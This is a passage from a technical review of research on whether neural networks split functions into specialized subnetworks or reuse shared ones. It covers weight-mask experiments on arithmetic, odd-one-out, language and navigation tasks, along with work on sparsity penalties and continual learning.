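The language version used BERT-Small, a Transformer with four layers, and sets of four sentences. In one task, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, and in the fourth the subject and verb did not agree, as in "the picture by the ministers interest people". One subroutine was to detect whether the subject is singular, and the other whether the verb is. A second task did the same for words such as "himself" and "themselves" and the nouns they refer to. Both tasks also had plural versions. The relevant noun was always the second word of the sentence, so a network could find it without using grammar. Lepori and colleagues accept this because they wanted to locate the subroutines rather than explain how they work.

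This design is a more demanding test than the arithmetic experiment. Training a network to add on some occasions and multiply on others directly encourages it to learn both operations, but the puzzle network only had to find the picture that broke the combined rule. Evidence of a separate "inside" detector would mean that the network had learned to break the task into parts without those parts being specified in training. Lepori and colleagues also use this distinction to question what Csordás and colleagues concluded from SCAN, where the masks did not target a subroutine such as "repeat".

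The design also makes the masks harder to trust. Csordás and colleagues' masks only had to reproduce what the full network already did, but a mask for "inside" has to accept pictures in which the shapes don't touch, which the full network had learned to reject. Because the mask search has to get new behaviour out of the frozen weights, it is more likely to construct a subroutine that the network never used. This problem affects the mask's training but not the final tests, whose three ordinary pictures follow the original rule.

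### What the subnetworks and their removal showed

Lepori and colleagues trained three networks for each combination of architecture and task, and three masks per subroutine for each network. The image networks were convolutional, either ResNet50 or Wide ResNet50. Nearly all the networks scored above 99% on their full task, but one ResNet50 reached only 75.9% on the inside-and-contact rule.

They also tried a vision Transformer, which applies the Transformer design to images, with 6 or 12 layers and several training settings. It never reached the 90% accuracy they required. Its best scores were 86% on contact and number, 54% on inside and number, and 46% on inside and contact. They left it out of the analysis, so the image results apply only to convolutional networks.

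The masks isolated their subroutines in all 16 combinations of architecture, task and subroutine. Each subnetwork did significantly better on the puzzles that depended on its own subroutine than on the other puzzles. When the subnetworks were removed, performance on the two sets of puzzles differed significantly in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

The clearest case was ResNet50 on inside and number, where removing either subnetwork damaged mainly its own subroutine. The arithmetic networks did not show this double dissociation. On number and contact, the effect was clear only for contact, and on inside and contact, it was not significant for either subroutine. BERT-Small showed the effect for three of its four subroutines, but not for the verb subroutine.

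Lepori and colleagues interpret the number-and-contact result as evidence that the networks implement contact in a small, modular subnetwork and number more diffusely. Their weight counts do not fit this description well, because in two of the three networks the contact masks kept between 6 and 8.2 million weights, while the number masks kept fewer than 0.7 million. Spare copies of the number subnetwork, like those in the networks that add two pairs of numbers, could explain why a small subnetwork is enough to judge number but removing it does little selective damage.

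They also measured the overlap between masks in one of the ResNet50 networks trained on "inside" and "number". The IoU between the masks for the two subroutines was 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers and 0.32 in the last layer, so the sharing was again greatest near the output. Three masks for "inside" were nearly identical, with an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, but the three masks for "number" had an IoU of only 0.13 to 0.52. If repeated searches for one subroutine find such different weights, a low overlap with another subroutine is weaker evidence that the two are separate. The overlap between the two subroutines was still lower in every layer than the overlap among masks for the same subroutine.

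### Comparison with untrained networks

Lepori and colleagues used networks with random weights as a control, and these often yielded a subnetwork that performed one subroutine and not the other. For ResNet50, subnetworks from trained networks were not significantly more selective than those from random networks on any of the six image subroutines. For BERT-Small, they were significantly more selective on three of the four subroutines. A subnetwork's selective performance is therefore not enough to show that training produced a specialized part.

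Overlap between masks has the same weakness. *Double-Scoring* (2026) describes masks that select subnetworks for several medical image tasks from a single frozen network, without any training of the weights. The masks for diagnosing breast cancer and classifying skin lesions overlapped heavily, while those for breast cancer and retinal disease used more distinct parts of the network. Overlap can therefore reflect similarity between tasks even when the underlying network has not learned any of them.

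Removal separated trained from random networks much better. The results differed significantly for seven of the ten subroutines compared across ResNet50 and BERT-Small. The exceptions were both subroutines of the inside-and-contact task and the number subroutine of the number-and-contact task. These are also the three ResNet50 cases in which removal had shown no significant selective damage.

This agreement is not surprising, because a random ResNet50 performs at chance on both sets of puzzles once the subnetwork is removed. Its difference is therefore zero, and exceeding it is almost the same as showing any selective damage. In random BERT-Small networks, removal often hurt the *other* subroutine more, which makes their difference easier to exceed. For the verb subroutine, the trained networks differ significantly from the random ones even though removing the subnetwork had no significant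 selective effect in the trained networks. The evidence is therefore strongest where a trained network passes both comparisons, as it does for inside and number.

### Pretraining

To test whether earlier training affects the separation, Lepori and colleagues repeated the language experiments with a BERT-Small already trained on general text. In all the language tasks, the damage from removing a subnetwork was more reliably selective, and the results depended less on the search's random starting point.

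The masks also tended to be smaller in the subject–verb tasks. For the verb in singular sentences, they shrank from between 1 and 3.4 million weights to between 17,000 and 65,000. General text often requires a network to track whether a noun or verb is singular, so the pretrained network may have had a compact way of doing this before training on the puzzles. However, two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn the singular version of the "himself" task, reaching only about 65% accuracy, so only one network is left for that comparison.

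Pretraining did not help the image networks. Lepori and colleagues pretrained ResNet50 with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. They used pictures from the puzzle tasks, while BERT-Small was pretrained on a much broader range of text. The different outcomes may be due as much to the pretraining data as to the difference between images and language.

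### An agent with closely related tasks

All these experiments compared functions that differ in an obvious way. When the tasks are nearly alike, the masks look very different. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) studied a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle toward a chosen species, such as a crab or an octopus.

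In *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring*, Laux, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. The network receives a description of the vehicle's situation and a context that identifies the task, and estimates how much future reward each possible action would bring. The context has one input for each kind of target, set to 1 for the current target and 0 for the others. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units, and a simpler version for a grid world has two layers of 32.

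Liu and colleagues trained a mask for each target, requiring the masked network to reproduce the full network's reward estimates. Pruning removed about 13% of the weights in the grid world and 33% in the underwater simulation. Of the remaining weights, 96.84% in the grid world and 98.23% in the underwater simulation were used for every target, while only 1.58% and 1.45% were specific to a task.

Most of those task-specific weights, 81.25% in the grid world and 85.46% underwater, connect the context inputs to the first hidden layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network uses the context to tell its tasks apart. It surely does, but masks would mark these weights as task-specific in almost any network with such inputs. When the target is a crab, the octopus input is zero, so its weights have no effect and the penalty removes them from the crab mask. Excluding the context connections,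 only about 0.3% of the weights in use are task-specific in the grid world and 0.2% underwater.

In the grid world, most subnetworks still did best on their own target, though the one for blue objects was less consistent. So a mask can isolate a task quite well while sharing about 97% of its weights with the other masks.

The high degree of sharing is plausible, since steering toward a crab and steering toward an octopus require the same skills. The exact percentages are less certain. The full underwater network had learned a mediocre strategy that did about equally well on every task, so it may not have learned to treat the targets differently. Matching every reward estimate is also harder than choosing the right action, which may force the masks to keep more weights. Liu and colleagues argue that pruning would have removed the shared weights if they were redundant, but this holds only if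 the penalty was strong enough.

### How much specialization there is

Superposition can hide specialization from weight masks, and Saha and colleagues found a similar problem with individual units. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next as an LSTM does, on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

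Saha and colleagues scored how well removing part of a network's activity impaired one task and spared the other. In networks whose units use tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, removing sets of individual units scored 0.00. Removing combinations of units scored 0.37 when the search used a rotation of the axes and 0.47 when it used a more general linear transformation. Networks with a different activation function, softplus, scored 0.59 even with sets of individual units. The effect was measured on data not used in the search, which matters because a more flexible search has more chances to find a separation. LSTMs also use tanh, so the LSTM in which both arithmetic operations collapsed could still separate them in combinations of units.

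The results so far show partial specialization in trained networks, which often have weights that matter much more for one function than for another. Neither the size of the masks nor the search procedure can fully explain this. Complete separation is not typical. The best evidence that two functions can be removed independently comes from a few of the odd-one-out networks. The arithmetic networks fall short of this separation, and the navigation network has almost no specialized weights beyond its context inputs.

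## Reuse: the same function computed by separate weights

A network that separates addition from multiplication may still learn addition twice if it has to add in two places. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, from four two-digit numbers. As before, the networks output only the last two digits of each answer, so for 47, 36, 81 and 25 they should output 83 and 06. Each sum has its own inputs and outputs, ten per digit, for a total of 80 inputs and 40 outputs.

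Both sums follow the same rule, and all four numbers are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 99, which should favour using one adder for both. The separate inputs and outputs make sharing harder, because c and d initially reach the hidden layers through different random weights from those of a and b. To share an adder, the network has to deliver both pairs to it in the same encoding and send each result to the right outputs. Csordás and colleagues assumed that learning this routing is easier than learning addition, so they expected the network to share one adder.

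### Removing one sum and keeping the other

A feedforward network cannot use the same adder for two sums at the same time. Each hidden unit has only one activity at a time, so if both pairs passed through the same weights, the network would mix them up. The researchers therefore ran the feedforward network twice for each example, first with the inputs for c and d set to zero, then with the inputs for a and b set to zero.

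An LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so it could add one pair after the other with a single adder. In the first version of the experiment, the LSTM received all four numbers at each of six steps and gave both answers at the end, so it could also add the pairs simultaneously, which takes two adders. The second version removed any advantage of adding them simultaneously. The LSTM received a and b for three steps and gave their sum, then received c and d for three steps and gave theirs, with no reset of its internal state in between.

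The researchers then trained one mask for a + b and another for c + d. The table shows the average accuracy in percent. Guessing would get about 1%.

| Weights in use | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d | LSTM with one pair at a time, a + b | LSTM with one pair at a time, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a + b mask only | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
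| All except the a + b mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| c + d mask only | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except the c + d mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 | 99 | 3 |

Without the weights for a + b, the feedforward network still gets 94% of the c + d sums right, and the LSTM gets all of them right. If both sums had depended on a single adder, removing it would have broken both, so this result is evidence against reuse. The networks for addition and multiplication did not show this double dissociation, which would have been a sign of specialization there because the two functions are different.

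The low figures are less informative. The mask for a + b drops the connections from the inputs c and d and those to the outputs for c + d, so the masked network cannot compute c + d, regardless of what its hidden layers could do. Removing the weights in the a + b mask likewise removes the main connections from a and b.

The overlap between the masks also suggests that the network computes the two sums with separate weights. The masks shared few weights in the hidden layers and none in the first and last layers, where the two sums use different connections by design.

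### An adder, not the adder

To find out whether the separation extends to the hidden layers, Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for one sum from those layers only. In the first and last layers, they kept the connections selected by a mask for the full task, so both sums still had inputs and outputs. The pattern was similar but mostly weaker (again in percent):

| Hidden weights removed | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d | LSTM with one pair at a time, a + b | LSTM with one pair at a time, c + d |
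|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 7 | 62 | 16 | 97 | 25 | 94 |
| Those for c + d | 63 | 8 | 99 | 16 | 76 | 42 |

The LSTM that receives all four numbers together separates the two sums well even by this test, but the LSTM that receives one pair at a time separates them less clearly. Without the hidden weights for c + d, it still gets 42% of those sums right, while its accuracy on a + b falls to 76%. Csordás and colleagues saw no difference between the two LSTM versions, which is true of the first table but less true of this one. Presenting the pairs separately may have led to a little more sharing, but the results also varied more between networks.

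As described earlier, accuracy on both sums stays at around 90% when the first and last layers are whole, which suggests that spare subnetworks can add. These subnetworks depend on a mixture of connections in the outer layers. After the feedforward network loses the hidden weights selected for a + b, it reaches only 20% accuracy with just the outer connections that the a + b mask left out, and 7% with just those that the full-task mask selected.

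The mask for a + b therefore finds *an* adder rather than *the* adder. Its hidden weights are sufficient to compute the sum, but the intact network can compute it without them. Shi and colleagues, who score each weight by removing it alone, warn that analyses of single weights can miss redundant pathways. If two adders can substitute for each other, removing a weight from either one may change very little.

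Redundancy also weakens part of the case against reuse. The network can still compute c + d after losing the hidden weights for a + b, but it can also still compute a + b if the outer layers are complete. Its ability to compute c + d without those weights therefore doesn't prove that the intact network never uses them for c + d.

The test with restricted outer layers is more convincing because removing the hidden weights for one sum damages that sum much more than the other. In the feedforward network, the other sum also becomes less accurate. Removing the hidden weights for a + b leaves c + d at 94% accuracy when all outer connections remain, but at only 62% when the full-task mask limits them. Some of those hidden weights probably contributed to both sums, and other connections compensated for their loss when the outer layers were unrestricted. The feedforward network thus has largely separate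 adders with some shared parts, while the LSTM that sees both pairs together has two nearly separate adders.

### Eleven shuffles of the same digits

Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse across tasks that a network learns one after another. They used permuted MNIST, a standard series of tasks in which each task shuffles the pixels of every MNIST image in its own fixed way and keeps the labels.

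A network can adapt to a new shuffle by changing only its first layer. Csordás and colleagues make this point in the slides for their conference talk, writing that "re-learning the first layer is enough". If the shuffle moves pixel 5 to position 300, the first layer only has to give position 300 the weights that position 5 had. Once it has done this for every pixel, the later layers receive the same signals as in the first task and can stay as they are.

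One feedforward network, with hidden layers of 800, 800 and 64 units, learned 11 of these tasks in turn. In this experiment, the researchers trained the weights and the mask together. After each task, they froze the weights the mask had kept, reset the others to new random values and started a new mask. On the next task, the network could use the frozen weights but not change them.

They treated the first layer differently, resetting it before every task and never freezing any of it, because earlier tasks might otherwise have occupied the weights needed to undo the new shuffle. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the first layer has 784 × 800 = 627,200 weights. The later layers have 691,840 weights in total, and every task could have used the same ones.

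While the network had enough free weights, tasks shared less than 20% of their weights in these later layers with earlier tasks, although 100% was possible. Sharing rose once a layer was full, and the output layer, with only 64 × 10 = 640 weights, filled first. *Explain to Not Forget* (2022), a study of another method for protecting earlier learning, similarly found that a small network could still learn further permuted tasks with less than 10% of its capacity free, apparently by reusing frozen parts.

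The result is weaker than the gap between 20% and 100% suggests, because a mask that picked weights at random would also share some with earlier tasks. If earlier tasks occupied 15% of a layer, about 15% of the new task's weights in that layer would be shared, and the figure would rise as the layer filled up. Csordás and colleagues conclude in their slides that modules "tend to resist sharing", but low sharing at first and more later would also be consistent with a search that neither favors nor avoids weights already in use.

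The procedure also gives new weights an advantage. The mask can only keep or remove a frozen weight, while training can also adjust a free weight to the task, and the mask penalty is the same for both. Each task also starts with a random first layer, so the frozen layers initially receive inputs they cannot use. They become useful only as the first layer learns to undo the shuffle, and by then the free weights have been learning too.

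In a further experiment, Csordás and colleagues biased the mask towards old weights by starting it with a 0.88 probability of keeping each weight from the previous task and a 0.5 or 0.27 probability of keeping each new one. Sharing in the later layers increased substantially, and it increased more with 0.27 than with 0.5. This shows that the search can settle on old weights if it starts close enough to them. They do not regard this as a general solution, because it is not normally known in advance which weights different examples should share.

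*EMAN* (2026), a more recent method for training one network on several tasks, starts with a single path for all tasks and adds separate capacity only when the training signals indicate a need for it. In controlled experiments, the tasks shared the path completely when it could represent everything they required, and the method added separate capacity when the shared path clearly had too little.

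Other work on permuted MNIST gives mixed evidence of reuse. In *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning* (2019), which also freezes what earlier tasks need, ten tasks occupied 18% of the neurons in the first hidden layer and 40% in the second. The second layer was full after about 25 tasks. That averages about 4% of the layer per task over the first ten tasks and over all 25, so new tasks seem to have taken up new neurons at a steady rate. If later tasks had fully reused the neurons already occupied, the second layer would have stopped filling after the first task.

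*Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) reports the reuse that Csordás and colleagues looked for but did not find, at least in the output layer. Its method keeps a range of plausible values for each weight and starts each new task from the ranges learned on earlier tasks. The network relied on 11 units in its last hidden layer, and the output weights of these units did not change between tasks. The paper attributes this to the first task already including all ten digits, so the network does not need to learn a new way of telling them apart.

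The training method therefore affects how much different tasks rely on the same weights, as *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) also found. The paper estimated how much each weight contributed to reducing the error on each task. Under ordinary training, these contributions were correlated across tasks in the second hidden layer, so changes to the same weights tended to reduce the error each time. The correlation largely disappeared when the method protected weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

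However, two tasks that use the same weights reuse a function only if those weights keep performing it for both. Ordinary training can overwrite what a weight did before, and *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* identifies the correlation in weight importance between tasks as the likely cause of catastrophic forgetting.

### Location and similarity

Csordás and colleagues conclude from the arithmetic experiments that sharing depends more on the location of a function's inputs and outputs than on what the function does. Addition and multiplication, which used the same inputs and outputs, shared many weights, while the two additions, which had separate inputs and outputs, shared few. Csordás repeats this conclusion in his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Systematic Generalization in Connectionist Models*.

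The contrast is clearest in the LSTM. Removing its addition weights left 6% accuracy on multiplication, whereas removing its weights for a + b left 100% accuracy on c + d. If similarity were the stronger influence, accuracy should have been lower on c + d than on multiplication.

The comparison changes location and similarity at once, so it can show which has the greater effect but not how large either effect is. Measuring each effect would require another case, such as a network that adds in one place and multiplies in another. Because masks identify weights by their position, only the hidden layers provide a fair test.

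Another weakness of the feedforward comparison is that the mask penalty was four times as strong for double addition as for addition and multiplication, which can reduce the overlap. This difference cannot explain the whole pattern, because the LSTM masks had the same penalty in both experiments.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small Transformer on two tasks that share both a function and its location. The tasks have three input numbers, a, b and c, and both need the remainder of a after division by 29. The first also needs the remainder of b after division by 31, and the second needs that of c after division by 23. The model always gives its answer at the same position in the sequence.

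For each remainder, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask over the neurons of the attention block to find a circuit whose output was similar whenever the remainder was the same and different otherwise. Removing the circuit for a's remainder from the model reduced accuracy to less than 4% on both tasks, whichever task they had used to find it. Removing the circuit for b's remainder reduced accuracy to 3% on the first task and 28% on the second, while removing the one for c's reduced it to 48% on the first and 5% on the second.

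The two tasks seem to reuse their shared computation. The damage from removing the other circuits is far from clean, but it is selective enough that just any removal would be unlikely to destroy the whole model. Such reuse fits the claim about location, since both tasks read *a* from the same place and use its remainder at the same place. It also fits the simpler view that networks share identical functions when the data arrive in the same form.

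Two interventions suggest that reuse depends on the form of the data. In the control described earlier, copying the input and output weights of one sum to the other made the two sums share their hidden layers almost completely. The second intervention is from Shi and colleagues, who used five arithmetic rules, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). They extracted the subnetworks for addition and multiplication, converted the output of the addition subnetwork back into the network's input format, and passed it to the multiplication subnetwork together with a.

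This combination computed a(a + b) without any retraining. In networks trained with the stronger sparsity penalties, it was at least as accurate as the full network on that rule. The addition and multiplication subnetworks could therefore be reused for a new computation when their inputs were in the right format. Location may matter mainly because data from different places tend to be encoded differently, a possibility that leads to the routing explanation discussed below.

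### Two good copies

One could object to calling any of this a failure, because nothing in these tasks rewards sharing. Training reduces the error on the two sums, and two perfect adders already bring it to zero. Sharing would save weights, but the feedforward network has at least 12 million, and training does not penalize it for using them all. Unlike in the earlier example of the shared multiplier, sharing would not extend the range of numbers that either adder can handle, because both pairs already cover 0 to 99.

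The network also had enough training data to learn each sum without sharing weights. Each sum has only 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs of operands. Training runs for 20,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or 2.56 million examples in total, so each adder is trained on a typical pair about 250 times. That would be enough even if the network memorized every answer.

This lack of pressure partly suits the question Csordás and colleagues asked, which was whether networks naturally reuse what they have learned. The results show fairly clearly that ordinary training did not lead these networks to share, although the biased masks show that they can. Chindemi (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, likewise observes that backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, does not by itself determine how a network should organize its weights so that it can reuse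 or adapt one function selectively.

Csordás and colleagues argue that duplication is harmful because it makes learning less data-efficient. Suppose an adder needs 10,000 examples to learn addition. Separate adders for a + b and c + d need 10,000 each, while a shared adder could learn from 5,000 of each, plus whatever the network needs to learn the routing. The saving grows with the number of places that need the function, and it matters most when one of them rarely gets any data. If a training set has a million examples of a + b and only a hundred of c + d, a separate adder for c + d must learn from just those hundred.

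Duplication is a much bigger problem if a network learns combinations of functions separately. In his thesis, Csordás points out that even for chains of simple one-input functions, the number of training examples must then grow exponentially with the length of the chain. With eight functions, there are 64 chains of two but 4,096 chains of four. A network that could reuse each function would not have to learn every chain from its own examples.

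The argument is sound but incomplete, because the experiments did not measure how much extra data a second adder requires. Csordás and colleagues did not reduce the amount of data and compare networks that share an adder with networks that have two. That comparison would also need to include the examples required to learn the routing, which they assumed to be easy but which their own results suggest is hard. If learning to route c and d to an existing adder takes as much data as learning to add them with new weights, a second adder requires no extra data.

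## How sparsity and capacity change specialization and sharing

The networks that learned two adders had millions more weights than they needed, and training did not penalize using all of them. This excess capacity might explain the specialization without reuse, and a network forced to use fewer weights might reuse them. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by shrinking networks, reducing the connections between their parts, and penalizing weights during training.

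### Small networks share more

Csordás and colleagues trained their addition and multiplication network in four sizes. The smallest had hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 units and about 260,000 weights. The largest had layers of 4,000 units and at least 48 million weights. Even the smallest could solve the task, but the proportion of addition weights that multiplication also used changed as the network grew. Networks too small for their task share more weights, so Csordás and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about why a network shares weights unless it is large enough.

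Part of this is chance overlap, which is greater in smaller networks. If two operations each used 100,000 weights chosen at random, they would share about 38,000 weights in the smallest network and about 200 in the largest.

The sharing that crowding causes is not reuse, because a shortage of weights raises overlap whether or not the overlap is useful. Addition and multiplication are different functions, so a small network that uses the same weights for both has become less specialized without learning a common part that both operations need. The rise in sharing on permuted MNIST once a layer was full is closer to reuse, because those tasks do have a function in common, but there too the overlap grew when the free weights ran out.

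### Two blocks with a thin connection

Béna and Goodman (2021) seem to find the opposite, since scarcity made their networks specialize more. Their study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, led to the 2025 paper described earlier and used two blocks of 100 neurons. Each block saw one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. A block can do its share by recognizing its own digit and receiving a single bit from the other block that indicates whether that block's digit is odd.

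One of the 2021 measures of specialization used weight masks. Béna and Goodman gave each frozen weight a trainable score, much as Ramanujan and colleagues had done with random networks, and kept only the 5% of weights with the highest scores. They trained one mask to recognize each digit and looked at where its weights were. Let A be the fraction of the weights for a block's own digit that lie in that block, and B the fraction of the weights for the other digit that lie there. The block's specialization is then

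(A − B) / (A + B)

The result is 0.8 if A is 90% and B is 10%, and 0.2 if they are 60% and 40%. Béna and Goodman checked that their masks performed much better on trained networks than on random ones. They chose the 5% limit so that A would equal 1 in the most sparsely connected networks, which fixes the top of the scale in advance.

For another measure, they retrained the output connections of a block and tested how well it could recognize either digit. They had to force the block's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, because without it the retrained connections recognized digits very well even if the weights inside the block were random. The last measure was how similar a block's activity stayed when they held one digit fixed and varied the other.

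By the mask measure, specialization did not increase substantially until fewer than about 11% of the possible connections between the blocks were present. By the other two measures, it started to rise only below 1%. For blocks of 100 neurons, these thresholds are 1,100 and 100 connections in each direction, for a task that needs one bit. The mask measure may rise earlier because the mask is limited to a small number of weights. Even if both blocks can recognize a digit, the mask will tend to select weights in the block that receives the picture directly.

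### Resources, tasks and time

In the 2025 paper, Béna and Goodman replaced the mask measure with an ablation test and varied more of the design. Specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between the blocks when each block received only its own digit, and mainly on block size when both blocks received both digits. Large blocks could each recognize both digits, and the blocks began to divide the work at about the size where one block could no longer recognize both.

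A difference in architecture explains the apparent conflict between Béna and Goodman's results and those of Csordás and colleagues. Csordás and colleagues' network is not divided into blocks, so a shortage of weights pushes different operations onto the same weights. Béna and Goodman's network is divided from the start, and specialization means that each block does only its own work. Sparse connections make it hard to pass work between blocks, and small blocks lack the capacity to duplicate each other's work, as larger blocks can.

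Removing spare copies still doesn't produce reuse. Recognizing a handwritten digit is the same function in either block, so a perfectly specialized network has learned it twice, just as the double-addition network learned two adders. Béna and Goodman's specialization scores are highest when this duplication is complete. They found stronger specialization when they used a separate set of letters for each block, which gave the blocks different functions to learn.

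The blocks also specialized less when the two digits were often equal, since each digit then carried much information about the other. Specialization was stronger when both blocks fed a common output than when they competed to give the answer. When they competed, one block often made all the decisions and so needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that one block deciding while the other supplies context could count as a division of labour that their measures miss.

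They also measured specialization at each time step. With unchanging pictures and many connections, it fell as soon as the blocks began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy pictures, each step brought new information, and specialization kept falling. When the digits appeared at different times, a block with nothing of its own to recognize began to specialize in its neighbour's digit.

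That last result points to a limit of weight masks in recurrent networks. A mask on an LSTM applies to every time step, so it shows which weights a function needs but not when. It can't show whether two functions use the same weights at different time steps, or whether a group of weights changes function partway through a sequence.

### A penalty on the weights

Shi and colleagues penalized weights while the network was learning, so that unnecessary weights could disappear from it. In the mask experiments, by contrast, the sparsity penalty affects only the mask, after the network has finished training.

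The main network has three hidden layers of 300 units and 194,700 weights. It receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 127, each written as seven binary digits, and computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once. Each rule has its own seven outputs for the last seven binary digits of the answer.

To find the weights for a rule, Shi and colleagues set one weight at a time to zero and measured the average squared change in that rule's outputs. In each layer, they kept the highest-scoring quarter of the weights, except any whose score was practically zero. Because they did not train this mask, it cannot have assembled a new function from unrelated weights, which was the main worry about learned masks. However, because they fixed the fraction at a quarter, the size of a subnetwork is not very informative when there is no penalty.

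Their specialization score starts with how a weight's importance is divided among the rules. If the shares are p₁ to p₅, the weight scores

z = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 0.2) / 0.8

A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. A layer's score is the average over its selected weights, with important weights counting more.

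Without a penalty, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 at the end of training, so the typical important weight contributed to several rules. With an L1 penalty of strength 5 on the paper's scale, the median was 0.883, about the score of a weight with 95% of its importance in one rule and 5% in another. Doubling the penalty to 10 brought no further increase (0.874). The effect built up slowly, and at strength 5 the score was still 0.516 after a fifth of the training. The first hidden layer remained weakly specialized throughout.

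At the same penalty strength, networks with an L2 penalty had larger subnetworks than networks with an L1 penalty, and those subnetworks preserved their rules less well and were less specialized in the deeper layers. An L1 penalty adds the absolute value of each weight to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds its square. As a weight shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the L1 pressure toward zero stays the same, while the L2 pressure becomes a hundred times weaker. L1 can therefore push a useless weight all the way to zero, whereas L2 tends to leave many small weights.

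Shi and colleagues support this with a proof for a simplified linear model. If each task depends on only a few input features, and these are not too strongly correlated with the rest, an L1 penalty selects exactly those features. They do not claim that the proof covers training a real network. They suggest that early layers stay shared because all the rules start from the same inputs, and that later layers turn those inputs into features that are easier to separate.

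Giving each rule its own outputs probably helps as well. The output weights then belong to one rule from the start, and the deepest hidden layer feeds directly into those outputs. Once the penalty has cut a unit in that layer off from all but one rule's outputs, every weight leading into the unit serves that rule alone. In Csordás and colleagues' experiment, addition and multiplication shared their outputs, so the output weights were not separated in this way. The rise from 0.277 to 0.883 is strong evidence that a penalty can produce specialization, but the effect may depend on each rule having its own outputs.

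The five rules include squaring twice, as a² and b². At a score of 0.883, weights on which two rules depend equally can account for at most 19% of the total importance in the layer, which leaves little room for a shared squaring circuit. But this is not evidence about reuse, because the network receives a and b together. As with double addition, a fair test would have to present one number at a time.

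### Who reuses the adder?

The best case for reuse in this study is the combination described earlier, in which the addition subnetwork passes its sum to the multiplication subnetwork to give a(a + b). Shi and colleagues also tried computing it as a² + ab. If a = 100 and b = 50, the correct answer is 15,000. The network keeps only the last seven binary digits, so it should return 24, the remainder after division by 128.

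On the first route, the addition subnetwork receives 100 and 50 and returns 22, the remainder of 150. The multiplication subnetwork then receives 22 and 100 and returns 24, the remainder of 2,200. On the second route, the squaring subnetwork turns 100 into 16, the multiplication subnetwork turns 100 and 50 into 8, and the addition subnetwork adds these to get 24.

The second route did nearly as well as the first, and both at least matched the full network when the penalty was 5 or 10. Both also worked without a penalty, so combining the subnetworks did not require sparsity, though they were much larger without it.

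The trained network could not have used either route itself. Its addition subnetwork runs from the input layer to the output layer, so the sum is available only at the output, too late to send to a multiplier that starts at the input. Shi and colleagues ran separate masked copies of the network one after another and moved the results between them. They therefore did the routing, the conversion to a readable format, and the reuse themselves.

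Even so, the hand-built combinations could have failed, since a multiplier that relied on some peculiarity of the original inputs might not have worked on a sum produced by another subnetwork. Their success also hints that the network does *not* reuse its own parts, because if it did, it might have done as well on a(a + b) as they did. A more direct test would be to remove the multiplication subnetwork and see whether the network fails on a(a + b) as well as on ab. Shi and colleagues tested their subnetworks by keeping them rather than removing them.

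The accuracies are for single binary digits, not whole answers. The weakest full network got 78.2% of the digits right on a(a + b). If errors in the seven digits were independent, it would get the whole answer right only about 18% of the time, so matching its accuracy is a modest achievement.

### Does regularization lead to generalization through modularity?

These findings bear on a broader argument in the LessWrong forum post *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, which its author marked as exploratory. Regularization methods, such as dropout and L1 or L2 penalties, stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The post argues that these methods help networks with new data by making them more modular.

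According to the post, penalties discourage connections, so a network keeps only those useful enough to outweigh the penalty. The post explains dropout differently, comparing the network to an ant colony, which has specialists but also all-rounders that can fill in when others die. If parts never failed, they could come to depend on each other so closely that they would no longer be distinct, while parts that failed nearly all the time would have to be interchangeable. A moderate failure rate favours parts that are somewhat specialized and somewhat redundant.

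The post also draws on a study of simulated evolution, *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013). Networks selected for both good performance and low connection costs became significantly more modular, and adapted faster to new conditions, than networks selected for performance alone.

The other idea from evolution is modularly varying goals, which Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005. The goal changes periodically (every 20 generations in their simulations, according to the post), but each new goal contains the same sub-problems as the old ones. For example, the goal might alternate between computing (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) and computing (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). A circuit with separate XOR parts has to change only the last step each time, while one without separate parts has to change throughout. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*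 (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes how such changes can also make evolution much faster than it is under a constant goal.

Of the conditions discussed here, varying goals come closest to encouraging reuse, because the same XOR part serves one goal after another. This reuse is across tasks; the circuit still needs one XOR for x and y and another for z and w, so it can be perfectly modular and contain the same function twice. Permuted MNIST is a similar set-up because every task requires telling digits apart, and the network there mostly learned new weights. But that network was trained on each task only once and could not change its old weights, so training never favored keeping one part that could serve several goals.

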